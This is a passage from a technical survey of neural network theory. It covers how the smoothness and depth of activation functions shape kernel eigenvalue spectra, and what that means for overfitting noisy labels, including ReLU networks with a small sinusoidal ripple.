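These conditions have infinitely many solutions. Adding (1 − z)^(−2Δ)·b(z) to one solution gives another whenever b(z) = b(1 − z), b is zero at the known point, and b vanishes fast enough near z = 0. Even so, tanh or GELU networks with two or three hidden layers of 64 or 128 units typically came within a few percent of the correct function. The tests included the three-dimensional Ising model, a standard model of magnets. No exact answer exists for it, so the networks' results were compared with independent numerical results.

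ReLU networks gave less smooth and less accurate functions. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the success of tanh and GELU to the smoothness of the physical solutions, which were among the smoothest functions that satisfy the conditions by three measures. Training a network with a strong bias toward low frequencies tends to select such a function. They also replaced the network with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials and penalized the high-degree terms exponentially. This also worked well in a few examples, but the best penalty strength varied from case to case, and they had no way to choose it without knowing the answer.

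## Fitting noisy data: smooth activations, ReLU, and ReLU with a ripple

When the training labels contain noise, a model that can reproduce more of the target can also reproduce more of the noise. With a suitable penalty or early stopping, smooth activation functions do better on smooth targets, and ReLU does better on rough ones. Without either, a wide ReLU network that fits every noisy label still makes errors however many examples it gets. Adding a tiny, fast ripple to ReLU can remove most of this error, at least in small experiments.

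### Bias and variance

Take n examples with labels yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + noise, where f* is the target and the noise has variance v. Write θᵢ for the target's coefficient on pattern i. As long as the effective dimension N(γ) of kernel ridge regression with penalty γ is well below n, the average squared distance between the fitted function and f* is roughly

error ≈ Σᵢ (γ/(λᵢ + γ))² θᵢ² + v · N(γ)/n

The first term, the bias, is the part of the target that the penalty removes. The second, the variance, comes from the noise: the model estimates the coefficient of each pattern from n noisy labels, which adds an error of about v/n per pattern. (The exact variance term squares each of the fractions λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ) that make up N(γ), which lowers it by at most half in the examples below.)

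Suppose we have 10,000 examples with noise variance 0.01 and use a penalty of 10⁻⁶. As found earlier, the effective dimension at this penalty is 1,570 for eigenvalues i⁻² and 13 for eigenvalues e⁻ⁱ. The table gives the bias plus the variance for a rough target, whose coefficients shrink at the same rate as those of a function with a jump, and for a very smooth target.

| Target | Eigenvalues i⁻² | Eigenvalues e⁻ⁱ |
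|---|---|---|
| Rough, θᵢ² = i⁻² | 0.0008 + 0.0016 | 0.068 + 0.00001 |
| Smooth, θᵢ² = e⁻ⁱ | almost 0 + 0.0016 | 0.000001 + 0.00001 |

On the rough target, the exponential spectrum gives an error almost 30 times larger, because the model discards everything after about the 14th pattern. On the smooth target, the power law gives an error about 110 times larger, because the model keeps more than 1,500 patterns that contain almost only noise.

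Part of this difference comes from using the same penalty for both spectra. Raising the penalty to about 0.0008 reduces the power law's error on the smooth target to 0.00007, only five times that of the exponential spectrum. Lowering the penalty so that the exponential spectrum can fit the rough target is not practical. The best fit to that target uses about 1,000 patterns, and with eigenvalues e⁻ⁱ this requires a penalty of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, far below the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. Early stopping is also impractical because the training time would have to be of order e¹⁰⁰⁰.

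Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis on the Learning Curve in Kernel Ridge Regression*, proved general bounds of this kind. Let the eigenvalues fall as i^−α, and let the part of the target beyond pattern i have squared size i^−β. Their bounds make the bias at most of order γ^min(β/α, 2) and the variance at most of order v·γ^(−1/α)/n. Choosing the best penalty gives an error of order

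n^(−β/(β+1)) if β < 2α, and n^(−2α/(2α+1)) if β > 2α

The first rate doesn't depend on α, so a well-tuned kernel learns a fairly rough target at the same rate whatever its exponent. The exponent limits the rate only for targets much smoother than the kernel. On S^d, an activation function of order s has α = 1 + (2s−1)/d, so on the circle the limit is n^−0.80 for ReLU and n^−0.89 for CELU. In ten dimensions the limits differ little, at n^−0.69 and n^−0.72. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, there is no such limit, and the error on a target whose coefficients also fall exponentially is about (log n)/n.

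### Bounds that depend on the smoothness order

Vakili and colleagues bounded the largest error anywhere on the sphere, instead of the average. Their activation functions are the rectified powers max(0, x)^s, and they assume that the target lies in the function space of the network's NTK. For inputs on S^d, the error at every point is at most of order

n^(−(2s−1)/(2(d+2s−1)))

up to logarithmic factors. If only the output weights train, the same formula holds with 2s+1 in place of 2s−1.

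The proof treats the kernel as the covariance of a random function, which remains partly uncertain after n noisy measurements. The error at any input is at most a constant times this remaining uncertainty. The information gain, which equals the effective dimension up to logarithmic factors, limits the sum of the squared uncertainties at the successive measurement points. Vakili and colleagues choose each new point where the uncertainty is currently largest, so the final uncertainty at any input can't exceed the average over the measurement points. Their bound is therefore roughly the square root of the ratio of the effective dimension to n. It requires points chosen this way, which end up spread almost evenly over the sphere, and does not apply to an arbitrary dataset.

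The table shows by what factor the number of examples must grow to halve the bound.

| Dimension d | ReLU, s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 64 | 10 | 7 |
| 10 | 4.2 million | 406 | 64 |

The bounds are far better for smoother activation functions, especially in ten dimensions, but each column covers a different set of targets. The function space for s = 3 is much smaller than the one for ReLU, and each bound covers even the hardest function in its space. A very smooth function belongs to all three spaces, and ReLU may learn it much faster than its own bound suggests, while a function with a sharp edge may belong to none of them. Vakili and colleagues give the same caution. In experiments, they drew targets from each network's own function space and used up to 8,192 points on spheres of one, two and three dimensions. The errors fell at rates consistent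 with the bounds, faster for larger s and more slowly in higher dimensions.

### Fitting every label

Engineers often train networks until the training error is almost zero, with no penalty at all. The formula for the error then fails, because N(0) is infinite. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, distinguish three outcomes as the number of examples grows. Overfitting is benign if the test error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it settles at a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. (In classification, catastrophic means no better than guessing.)

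To predict which one occurs, they start from a formula that physicists and learning theorists had derived for kernel regression. Without a penalty, the model behaves as though it had one anyway, of a size κ at which the effective dimension equals the number of examples:

Σᵢ Lᵢ = n, where Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

The test error, measured on new noisy labels, approaches the noise variance multiplied by

n / Σᵢ Lᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)

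The denominator counts the patterns that the model has partly learned, since a term is close to zero when Lᵢ is near 0 or 1. The noise is fitted by a combination of these patterns, so the fewer there are, the larger the coefficient each one needs.

For eigenvalues i^−α, replacing the sums by integrals and integrating by parts gives a denominator of n/α. The test error is therefore α·v, of which v is unavoidable, and the overfitting is tempered. For eigenvalues e⁻ⁱ, the denominator is only about 1 however large n is, so the test error grows as n·v and the overfitting is catastrophic, much like when a polynomial with n coefficients is drawn through n noisy points. Mallinar and colleagues also found a benign case without a penalty, in which the eigenvalues fall as i^−1 with an extra logarithmic factor. They know of no standard kernel whose eigenvalues decay this slowly.

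For an activation function of order s on S^d, the excess error is (2s−1)·v/d, where v is the noise variance. With ReLU, this equals the noise variance on a circle and a tenth of it in ten dimensions. With CELU, it is three times as large in each case. GELU's eigenvalues fall exponentially in the degree, and the same calculation gives an error that grows as n^(1/d), where n is the size of the dataset. This growth is catastrophic in every dimension, since it has no bound as n increases, but in ten dimensions the error only doubles when the dataset grows about a thousandfold.

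These predictions treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian random variables, although real eigenfunctions are not. The case of inputs on a line is simple enough to check by hand. As n grows, interpolation with the Laplace kernel approaches straight lines between neighboring points. At a fraction t of the way from one point to the next, the noise in the prediction has variance (t² + (1−t)²)·v, which averages to 2v/3. The formula predicts an excess of v, so it gets the type of overfitting right but overstates the excess by half.

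Cheng and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they measured the variance for inputs on a disk. The variance stayed bounded for the Laplace kernel but kept growing with n for the NTK of a network with one hidden layer, although Mallinar and colleagues classify ReLU NTKs as tempered. According to Cheng and colleagues, the Gaussian assumption is safe when the penalty is at least about as large as the n-th eigenvalue, but can fail when the penalty is smaller. So eigenvalues alone don't determine how harmful unregularized overfitting is.

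Mallinar and colleagues' experiments matched their three types. They trained kernels on pure noise over a sphere. The Laplace kernel's error leveled off, while the Gaussian kernel's grew with n unless they added a penalty. Raising the dimension lowered the Gaussian kernel's error and delayed its growth. They also trained a residual network to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 after flipping some of the training labels. When they trained it to fit every label, its test error rose with the share of flipped labels and did not disappear as the training set grew. On photographs of house numbers, stopping training early brought the error close to zero despite the flipped labels.

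### Why the damage does not shrink

A fitted function can pass through every noisy label and still be almost correct if it follows the target nearly everywhere and jumps to each label in a very thin spike. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) showed that typical kernels do not produce such functions, because thin spikes need large derivatives.

In d dimensions, a spike of height 1 and width w has r-th derivatives of size w^−r over a volume of w^d, so its squared norm in the Sobolev space H^r is about w^(d−2r). The typical spacing between n random points is n^(−1/d), and putting a spike of that width at every point gives a total squared norm of about n^(2r/d). The smoothest function through all the labels therefore has a squared norm of at most about this size. Halving the width of every spike multiplies the total by 2^(2r−d). For the NTK of an activation function of order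 s, 2r − d equals 2s − 1, so the total doubles for ReLU and rises eightfold for CELU.

If a function's norm stays within a constant factor of the minimum, its spikes can therefore be no narrower than a fixed fraction of the spacing. More data adds more spikes but makes each one proportionally thinner, so the function is wrong on the same fraction of the input space for every n.

Haas and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise for Sobolev orders r between d/2 and 3d/4. If a function's training error is below the noise variance by a constant fraction and its norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum, then its excess error is at least a constant times v, with high probability. The function does not have to fit the labels exactly, so the theorem also applies to networks that stop training somewhat late. On part of a sphere, it covers the ReLU NTK in two or more dimensions and the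 ReLU NNGP kernel in six or more.

A second theorem removes the upper limit on r. It holds for kernels on the whole sphere with any Sobolev order above d/2, and for noise whose variance differs from place to place. But it covers only the average over random datasets, and only functions produced by gradient descent or ridge regression. The training time must be at least of order n^(2r/d), about the time the network needs to learn n patterns. Holzmüller and Schölpple note that these results extend to all the finitely smooth activation functions whose function spaces they identified, such as ELU, SELU and CELU. The function spaces of tanh and GELU are not Sobolev spaces, so the theorems don't cover them, although the eigenvalue formula suggests that networks with these activations overfit more harmfully.

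The argument doesn't depend on kernels. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, proved the result for Sobolev norms that measure derivatives by their p-th powers, for any p ≥ 1, even though finding the smoothest interpolating function is not a linear problem when p ≠ 2. The proof covers orders r between d/p and 1.5d/p, which for p = 2 is the range of Haas and colleagues' first theorem. If the function's norm may be up to C times the minimum, the excess error is still at least of order C^(−pd/(rp−d)). For p = 2, this is the volume that the spikes fill in the rough argument above.

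### A kernel with a spike

As a remedy, Haas and colleagues propose making thin spikes easier for the model to fit. They add a second kernel to an ordinary one. The second kernel has height q and is almost zero unless its two inputs nearly coincide. On the training points, the kernel matrix changes from K to approximately K + qI, where I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression uses this same matrix when its penalty is γ = q/n. The new model passes through every label, but away from the training points the spikes vanish and it makes the same prediction as ridge regression.

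They proved that, in any fixed dimension, the error of this model approaches the lowest possible value as n grows if the spikes become lower and thinner at suitable rates. With the best choice of height, the error falls at the same rate as with a well-tuned penalty, up to logarithmic factors, so fitting all the noise neither helps nor hurts. However, the height of the spikes plays the same role as the penalty and needs the same tuning.

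To carry this over to a network, one needs an activation function that produces the desired kernel. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021), in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*, had shown how to find one. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, they set the NTK's power series Σₖ (1 + k)cₖ²ρᵏ equal to the desired kernel Σₖ aₖρᵏ, whose coefficients must not be negative, and solved for the Hermite coefficients cₖ:

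φ(z) = Σₖ ±√(aₖ/(1 + k)) · hₖ(z)

The sign of each term is free, so one kernel belongs to many activation functions, and these can look completely different. Haas and colleagues applied the formula to a narrow Gaussian spike. With all the signs positive, the result grows explosively for large inputs. With signs that alternate in pairs (two positive, two negative, and so on), it is close to

(1/a)·(sin az + cos az)

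where 1/a is the width of the spike, in radians. A narrow spike in the kernel therefore corresponds to a fast, shallow wave in the activation function.

### ReLU with a ripple

For their experiments, Haas and colleagues chose a = 100, which gives the activation function

ReLU(z) + 0.01·(sin 100z + cos 100z)

The ripple is at most 0.015 in magnitude, so on a plot the function looks almost the same as ReLU. But the ripple's slope swings between −1.41 and 1.41, and the NTK depends on the slope. When pre-activations have variance 1 and there are no biases, the ripple adds a spike to the kernel that is as high as the ReLU kernel and about 0.01 radians wide.

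The effect on the eigenvalues is large. The table gives approximate values on the circle for this network.

| Frequency k | ReLU | ReLU with ripple |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 0.0032 | 0.0072 |
| 12 | 0.00073 | 0.0047 |
| 50 | 0.000041 | 0.0036 |
| 100 | 0.000010 | 0.0024 |

From frequency 2 to frequency 100, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of 7,800 for ReLU but only 34 with the ripple. The low frequencies still have the largest eigenvalues, so the network still learns the broad shape of the target first. At higher frequencies, the eigenvalues stay nearly flat over a wide range, so the network can combine many fast waves that add up to a narrow spike at a training point and cancel elsewhere.

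The training data were 15 random points on a circle. The target was the first coordinate, and the label noise had variance 0.25. Each network had one hidden layer of 20,000 units, started with an output of exactly zero, and trained on one example at a time for 2,500 epochs with a learning rate of 0.04. The ReLU network's test error rose as it fitted the noise. The network with the ripple fitted all 15 labels quickly, and its test error kept falling until it was nearly optimal.

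Haas and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with new data and new initial weights. The ReLU networks' predictions were about right on average but varied widely from run to run. With the ripple, predictions varied much less and were biased slightly toward zero, as one would expect from a penalty. ReLU networks would have done about as well if training had stopped at exactly the right moment. The ripple removes the need to find that moment, but the researchers had to choose its amplitude and frequency, and other values performed worse.

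After training, they removed the ripple from the activation function and kept the weights. The remaining ReLU network followed the target smoothly, while the discarded part contained the spikes that fitted the noise. Removing the ripple could also be useful, because a network that fits noisy labels is necessarily wrong right next to some training points, and this step removes those errors.

This test used 15 points in one dimension and networks close to the kernel regime. Haas and colleagues raise the open question of whether anything similar works for deep networks or complex data. The ripple also has to change with the size of the dataset. ReLU with a fixed ripple still has a kink and the same function space as ReLU, so the theorems on harmful overfitting apply to it for large datasets. On a circle, spikes 0.01 radians wide begin to overlap at several hundred points.

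Plain ReLU and ReLU with a ripple have the same smoothness order and the same eigenvalue exponent at very high frequencies, but only one of them overfits harmfully on these data. The difference comes from the constants, which statements about function spaces leave out.

### The spectrum as a design choice

Simon and colleagues intended their construction as a way to design networks by choosing a kernel that suits the task and then computing the activation function from it. The construction covers every kernel that a fully connected network of any depth can have on inputs of equal length. In the kernel regime, one hidden layer with the right activation function can therefore replace a deep network. They also proved that some kernels are possible only with a single nonlinear hidden layer.

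Simon and colleagues tested this by imitating a ReLU network with four hidden layers. Polynomials built from the first few Hermite terms reproduced the shape of several target kernels at a width of 262,144 units, but networks with such activation functions usually diverged in training. They therefore fitted a mixture of a shifted ReLU, a cosine and a straight line to the deep network's kernel. They trained a one-hidden-layer network with this activation function to predict the quality of red wines from 11 measurements, using 800 examples. Its training and test errors closely followed those of the deep network throughout training, and it reached a low training error many times faster than a one-hidden-layer ReLU network. The match was also good on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. It was less reliable when the inputs differed in length.

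Their second task was parity, which means deciding whether a string of 11 bits contains an odd number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a kernel that treats similar inputs alike is badly suited to it. They chose a sine activation function, whose kernel is an odd function, like the target, and falls to about a thousandth of its peak when one bit changes. They trained on half of the 2,048 strings and tested on the other half.

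| Network | Test error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, four hidden layers | 2.82 | 29% |
| 10 sin 6z, one hidden layer | 0.67 | 82% |
| ½ sin 6z, one hidden layer | 0.02 | 100% |
| Prediction for an ideal odd kernel | 0.5 | 75% |

The ideal kernel gets 75% because it can infer the answer for the roughly half of strings that are exact opposites of a training string, and does no better than chance on the rest. The network with 10 sin 6z performed roughly as the kernel predicts. The one with ½ sin 6z has the same kernel apart from a constant factor, yet it learned the rule itself. Simon and colleagues don't settle why, but note that the reason must lie outside the kernel regime. One possibility is that a network with a small output has to move its weights further to fit the labels, which gives it more chance to learn features.

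Choosing the activation function can flatten the spectrum, steepen it, or remove the even or odd degrees, but it cannot make the network learn fine detail first. On S^d, the term ρᵖ contributes (p−k)/(p+k+d+1) times as much to the eigenvalue at degree k+2 as to the one at degree k. This ratio is always below 1, and no coefficient can be negative. A fully connected network in the kernel regime, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, therefore never learns degree k+2 faster than degree k, whatever its activation function.

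## Deep networks: when tanh becomes rougher than ReLU

Adding hidden layers does not change how fast a ReLU kernel's eigenvalues fall at very high frequencies, but it has a large effect at lower frequencies, which depends on the activation function. With random weights and enough layers, a tanh network's output varies far more rapidly with its input than that of a ReLU network of the same depth, even though tanh is analytic and ReLU has a kink.

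### Why the exponent survives

The NNGP kernel of a deep network comes from applying one function, κ, again for each hidden layer. It takes the correlation ρ between the pre-activations of two inputs in one layer and returns their correlation in the next. For ReLU without biases,

κ(ρ) = (1/π)·[ρ(π − arccos ρ) + √(1−ρ²)]

Near ρ = 1, with t = 1 − ρ, κ(ρ) is approximately 1 − t + 0.30·t^(3/2). Applying κ twice gives 1 − t + 0.60·t^(3/2), which doubles the coefficient but keeps the same fractional power. That power determines the exponent of the eigenvalue decay, so depth affects only the constant. Bietti and Bach proved that this constant grows linearly with depth for the NNGP kernel and quadratically for the NTK. On the circle, *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) estimates the NTK's eigenvalue at frequency k as about D²/k² for a ReLU network of depth D.

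For a network with h hidden layers and biases, Chen and Xu found that the tail of the NTK's power series is proportional to h(h+1), so it is 55 times as large with ten hidden layers as with one. Much of this increase comes from growth of the whole kernel, whose value at identical inputs is proportional to h+1. Relative to that value, the tail grows tenfold.

Holzmüller and Schölpple extended the result to every finite smoothness order from 1 up, but the constants can grow much faster than they do for ReLU. For ELU with α = 1, composing the maps shows that 50 hidden layers multiply the coefficient of the fractional power by about 1,350, against 50 for ReLU. (This calculation, like those below, assumes pre-activations of variance 1 in every layer unless stated otherwise.)

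With step activations, adding depth enlarges the function space. The kernel contains t^(1/2), and each further application of the map takes another square root, giving t^(1/4), then t^(1/8). With h hidden layers, the NNGP eigenvalues fall as k^−(d+2^(1−h)), and the function space is the Sobolev space of order d/2 + 2^(−h). (In Holzmüller and Schölpple's notation this is d/2 + 2^(1−L), where L also counts the output layer.) However, Bietti and Bach point out that gradient descent cannot train the inner layers, because the step function has zero slope almost everywhere.

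Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2025) describe the same roughening geometrically in *Fractal and Regular Geometry of Deep Neural Networks*. On an ordinary sphere, the curves along which a random step network takes a given value are fractals of dimension 1.5 with one hidden layer, 1.75 with two and 1.875 with three. With more layers, the dimension approaches 2, that of the sphere.

Polynomial activation functions also gain from depth, because the highest degree the network can produce grows exponentially with the number of layers.

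Bietti and Bach tested whether depth helps in practice for ReLU by classifying handwritten digits from MNIST with the exact kernels. The NTK's accuracy was 98.49% with one hidden layer, 98.53% with two and 98.46% with four. In a test that used a limited number of random units on synthetic data, two hidden layers did worse than one.

### From one layer to the next

The exponent describes only pairs of inputs that are almost identical. Iterating κ shows how depth affects other pairs. For GELU, κ is the closed-form kernel given earlier, divided by its value at ρ = 1. For tanh, κ can be computed from the Hermite coefficients. The table shows the correlations of two pairs of inputs, initially 0.5 and 0.99, as they pass through networks without biases.

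| Hidden layers | ReLU, from 0.5 | GELU, from 0.5 | tanh, from 0.5 | ReLU, from 0.99 | GELU, from 0.99 | tanh, from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.991 | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.992 | 0.981 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.997 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

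With ReLU, all inputs become alike, so a deep random network is almost constant on the sphere. With tanh, even inputs 8 degrees apart end up nearly uncorrelated, so the output changes almost completely over that distance. GELU lies in between. Both pairs of inputs approach a correlation of 0.76, so the output of a very deep random GELU network is a constant, which accounts for 76% of the variance, plus rapid variation, which accounts for the rest.

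These limits are fixed points of κ. Tsuchida and colleagues gave conditions under which a kernel has a unique fixed point, as ReLU's does, and showed that GELU and ELU kernels can lack one. To illustrate the consequence, they used the NNGP kernels of networks up to 64 layers deep to fit one cycle of a noisy sine wave on a circle. As depth increased, the ReLU kernel underfitted and the GELU kernel overfitted. They stress that neither tendency is good or bad in itself.

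Whether nearby inputs move apart depends on the slope of κ at ρ = 1, which we can call χ. A small difference 1 − ρ grows by a factor of χ per layer. If a share B of the pre-activation variance comes from random biases,

χ = (1 − B) · (average of φ′(Z)²) / (average of φ(Z)²)

for a standard normal Z. Without biases, χ is the average degree of the activation function's Hermite terms, weighted by their squared coefficients. Tanh is odd and has no constant term, so its average must be above 1. A large constant term, as in a Gaussian bump, pulls the average down.

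| Activation function | s | χ without biases | Bias share B that brings χ down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cumulative distribution | ∞ | 0.28 | |
| Gaussian, exp(−z²/2) | ∞ | 0.33 | |
| ReLU, LeakyReLU | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ELU with α = 1 | 2 | 1.04 | 3% |
| GELU | ∞ | 1.07 | 7% |
| tanh | ∞ | 1.18 | 15% |
| Squared ReLU | 2 | 1.33 | 25% |

The smoothness order does not predict χ. The analytic functions in the table include both the smallest values and one of the largest.

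χ also depends on the scale of the pre-activations. A Gaussian bump has χ above 1 when its standard deviation is less than about 0.64 times that of the pre-activations. For tanh, χ is close to 1 when the pre-activations are small, and it grows without limit as they become large and tanh approaches a step function.

The values in the table also depend on the network keeping its scale from layer to layer. When the weights are chosen to hold the variance at 1, a small error in the variance shrinks by more than half at each tanh layer, stays the same with ReLU, and grows by about 14% per layer with GELU. A deep GELU network without normalization layers would therefore drift away from these values.

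### Low disorder, sparse, high disorder

In *Spectral complexity of deep neural networks*, Di Lillo, Marinucci and colleagues (2024) use χ to classify networks. They study the output of an infinitely wide random network on the sphere and the share of its variance at each degree k. As here, they choose the weight and bias variances so that every layer's pre-activations have variance 1.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the low-disorder regime, and its output approaches a constant exponentially fast as layers are added. The Gaussian activation function is in this regime, and at 20 layers its highest and lowest outputs on the sphere differed by about 0.00003 on average. If χ is above 1, as for tanh, the network is in the high-disorder regime, and its variance moves to exponentially higher degrees. ReLU has χ = 1, the boundary between the two, which is called the sparse regime.

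An identity in their paper explains what happens at the boundary. The average of k(k+d−1), weighted by the share of variance at each degree k, equals d·χ^h, which for ReLU is d at every depth. As depth grows, more of the variance moves into the constant component, as the table of correlations shows, and that component contributes nothing to the average. The little variance that remains must therefore spread to higher and higher degrees. Depth concentrates a ReLU network's output on the lowest frequencies and also makes its high-frequency tail heavier, while the exponent stays the same.

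Both effects appear in simulations of networks with hidden layers of 500 units and inputs on an ordinary sphere. Each entry is the highest degree needed to capture the given share of the variance.

| Hidden layers | ReLU, 99% | ReLU, 99.99% | tanh, 50% | tanh, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 | 36 | 3 | 15 |
| 40 | 3 | 48 | 15 | 135 |
| 60 | 2 | 52 | 77 | 547 |
| 80 | 1 | 59 | 399 | above 1,537 |

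The tanh numbers agree well with the theory, in which typical degrees grow as the square root of χ^h, or by a factor of 5.1 every 20 layers. The degree that captures half the variance rose from 15 to 77 to 399, by factors of 5.1 and 5.2.

The later geometric paper illustrates this with the curves on an ordinary sphere where the network's output is zero. Their expected total length is 2π·χ^(h/2), which equals one equator for ReLU at any depth and nearly 700 equators for tanh with 80 hidden layers.

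The 2024 paper seems to have swapped two entries in its list of activation functions. It classifies GELU as low-disorder and the normal cumulative distribution as high-disorder, but the formula for χ gives 1.07 for GELU and 0.28 for the normal cumulative distribution. GELU also does not fit the high-disorder theorem exactly, because 76% of its variance stays at degree 0 and only the rest moves to higher degrees.

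The classification is sensitive to how the biases are initialized. Any random bias moves ReLU into the low-disorder regime, and tanh also enters it when biases supply more than 15% of the variance. *Phase Transitions in the Fluctuations of Functionals of Random Neural Networks* (2026) derives the regimes from the fixed points of κ and their stability, which Tsuchida and colleagues had studied earlier.

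### Random functions of bits

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, had reached a similar conclusion for different inputs, strings of d numbers that are each +1 or −1. Each eigenfunction there is a product of some of the coordinates, and the number of coordinates in the product plays the role of the degree.

One experiment tested a claim that random neural networks are biased toward simple functions, using 10,000 random networks with two hidden layers of 40 units. It recorded the sign of each network's output on all 128 binary strings of length 7. With ReLU, a single function came up more than 10% of the time. With error function (erf) activations and a weight variance of 4, no function came up twice.

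The eigenvalues of the NNGP kernel explain the difference. For ReLU with weight and bias variances of 2, the constant pattern accounts for more than 80% of the variance. For erf without biases, even degrees vanish and most of the variance is linear, but larger weights spread it over higher degrees. In an erf network with 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the odd degrees have equal eigenvalues. The network's output is then white noise among odd functions, so simple ones are no more likely than complex ones. Only the weak ordering already seen on the sphere still holds, in which degree k+2 never has a larger eigenvalue than degree k.

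Yang and Salman also asked which depth is best for learning a pattern of a given degree. As a rough guide, they used the share of the kernel's total that belongs to that degree. On strings of length 128, the depth that maximized this share increased with the degree, much more for erf than for ReLU. Adding layers beyond that depth reduced the share. They then trained ReLU networks on polynomials of different degrees, and the depth with the lowest validation loss increased with the degree, as predicted. They also found an optimal depth on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the share was only loosely related to the loss, and they call it an imperfect indicator.

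Their theory also suggests why changes at low degrees matter more than the exponent for most real data. Inputs with 576 coordinates, about the size of a small digit image, have roughly 5 × 10¹¹ patterns of degree 5, while ImageNet has about 15 million images. A dataset of that size is too small to reveal eigenvalues beyond the first few degrees.

### How depth removes tanh's smallest eigenvalues

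With one hidden layer, tanh has extremely small eigenvalues when the data lie in few dimensions, because the network barely distinguishes nearby inputs. Panigrahi and colleagues proved that depth removes this problem. If the inputs are separated by δ, a depth of order log(1/δ) raises the smallest eigenvalue of the last hidden layer's Gram matrix to at least exp(−c√(log n)), which is larger than any inverse power of the number of points n.

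Their proof uses the behavior shown in the table of correlations. Each tanh layer roughly preserves the length of its input vectors and shrinks the inner products between different ones. Once these inner products are small, the diagonal dominates the kernel matrix, which then cannot have tiny eigenvalues. The proof considers the matrix with entries ρᵖ, where p is of order log n. If p equals ln n, then for any n the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to less than 1 once every correlation is below 1/e, or 0.37. Inputs that start at a correlation of 0.99 reach this point after about 37 layers. Inputs only 0.001 radians apart need about 60 more, because the angle between them grows by only 18% per layer.

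Large eigenvalues let a network fit any labels quickly, including random ones, but this does not mean that it learns anything about other inputs. As depth grows, the tanh NTK, divided by its value at identical inputs, approaches 0 for every pair of different inputs. A network with this limiting kernel memorizes the training labels and predicts zero on all other inputs.

The ReLU NTK has a similar problem, even though the output of a deep random ReLU network is nearly constant. After h layers, the angle between two inputs is about 3π/h. The next layer therefore multiplies their NTK value by roughly 1 − 3/h and adds nearly 1, so the value grows as h/4. For identical inputs it grows as h, so the ratio of the two approaches 1/4. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) gives the same limit and predicts that the remaining gap closes about as fast as 1/h. The ratio converges slowly. For inputs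 with an initial correlation of 0.5, it is still 0.37 after ten hidden layers. With the limiting kernel, a network fits every training label and predicts approximately the average label everywhere else. Extreme depth is therefore harmful in the kernel regime with either activation function, which fits Yang and Salman's finding of an optimal depth.

### Deep GELU and tanh kernels

Holzmüller and Schölpple left open how depth affects the function spaces of tanh, GELU and similar activation functions, because precise decay rates exist only for one hidden layer. GELU's kernel has a closed form, which allows a direct calculation.

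The eigenvalues of a one-hidden-layer GELU kernel shrink by a factor of 3.73 per degree because the kernel has a singularity at ρ = 2. With two hidden layers, the kernel is κ(κ(ρ)), which becomes singular when the inner κ reaches 2, at ρ = 1.70. Each further layer moves the singularity closer to 1.

| Hidden layers | Singularity at ρ = | Drop in eigenvalue per degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.73 |
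| 2 | 1.70 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 2.27 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 1.79 |

For GELU, unlike ReLU, each added layer enlarges the function space. The eigenvalues still decay exponentially, but over ten degrees they shrink by a factor of about 500,000 with one hidden layer and about 340 with ten hidden layers.

Tanh has no closed-form kernel, and its singularity is already at ρ = 1 and stays there when the map is composed. A rough estimate suggests that the eigenvalues still fall as an exponential of k^(2/3), and that each layer stretches the frequency scale by a factor of √χ, an increase of about 8.5%. This estimate is not a proof, but if it is right, depth enlarges the function space for tanh too.

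### Residual connections, normalization and convolutions

Most modern deep networks add other operations to a plain stack of layers, such as residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Holzmüller and Schölpple sketch how their proof could cover both, but have not worked out the details. RMSNorm only rescales the kernel at each layer, and residual connections add kernels together. Neither should change the fractional power that sets the exponent.

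The same recursion shows that residual connections greatly weaken the effect of depth at low frequencies. Suppose each block normalizes its input, applies one hidden layer, and adds a result of variance 1 to the running total. After m blocks, the total has variance m + 1, so the next block changes only a small part of it. That block multiplies the slope at ρ = 1 by (m + 1 + χ)/(m + 2), whereas a plain layer multiplies it by χ. Over 80 tanh blocks, the slope grows by a factor of about 2, compared with nearly 500,000 over 80 plain tanh layers. The difference between ReLU and tanh that builds up in a plain deep network would therefore be small in a residual one, at least at initialization.

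In convolutional networks, depth can change the exponents themselves. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies kernels of networks that combine small patches of the input into larger ones layer by layer. If a pattern depends on only a few adjacent patches, how fast its eigenvalues fall depends on the dimension of those patches, not of the whole input. For a ReLU NTK, the eigenvalues could fall as k^−2 for a pattern that varies in one dimension, compared with k^−11 for a fully connected network on ten-dimensional inputs. The advantage disappears if all hidden layers after the first use polynomial or infinitely smooth activation functions, so here a kink in the later layers does matter.

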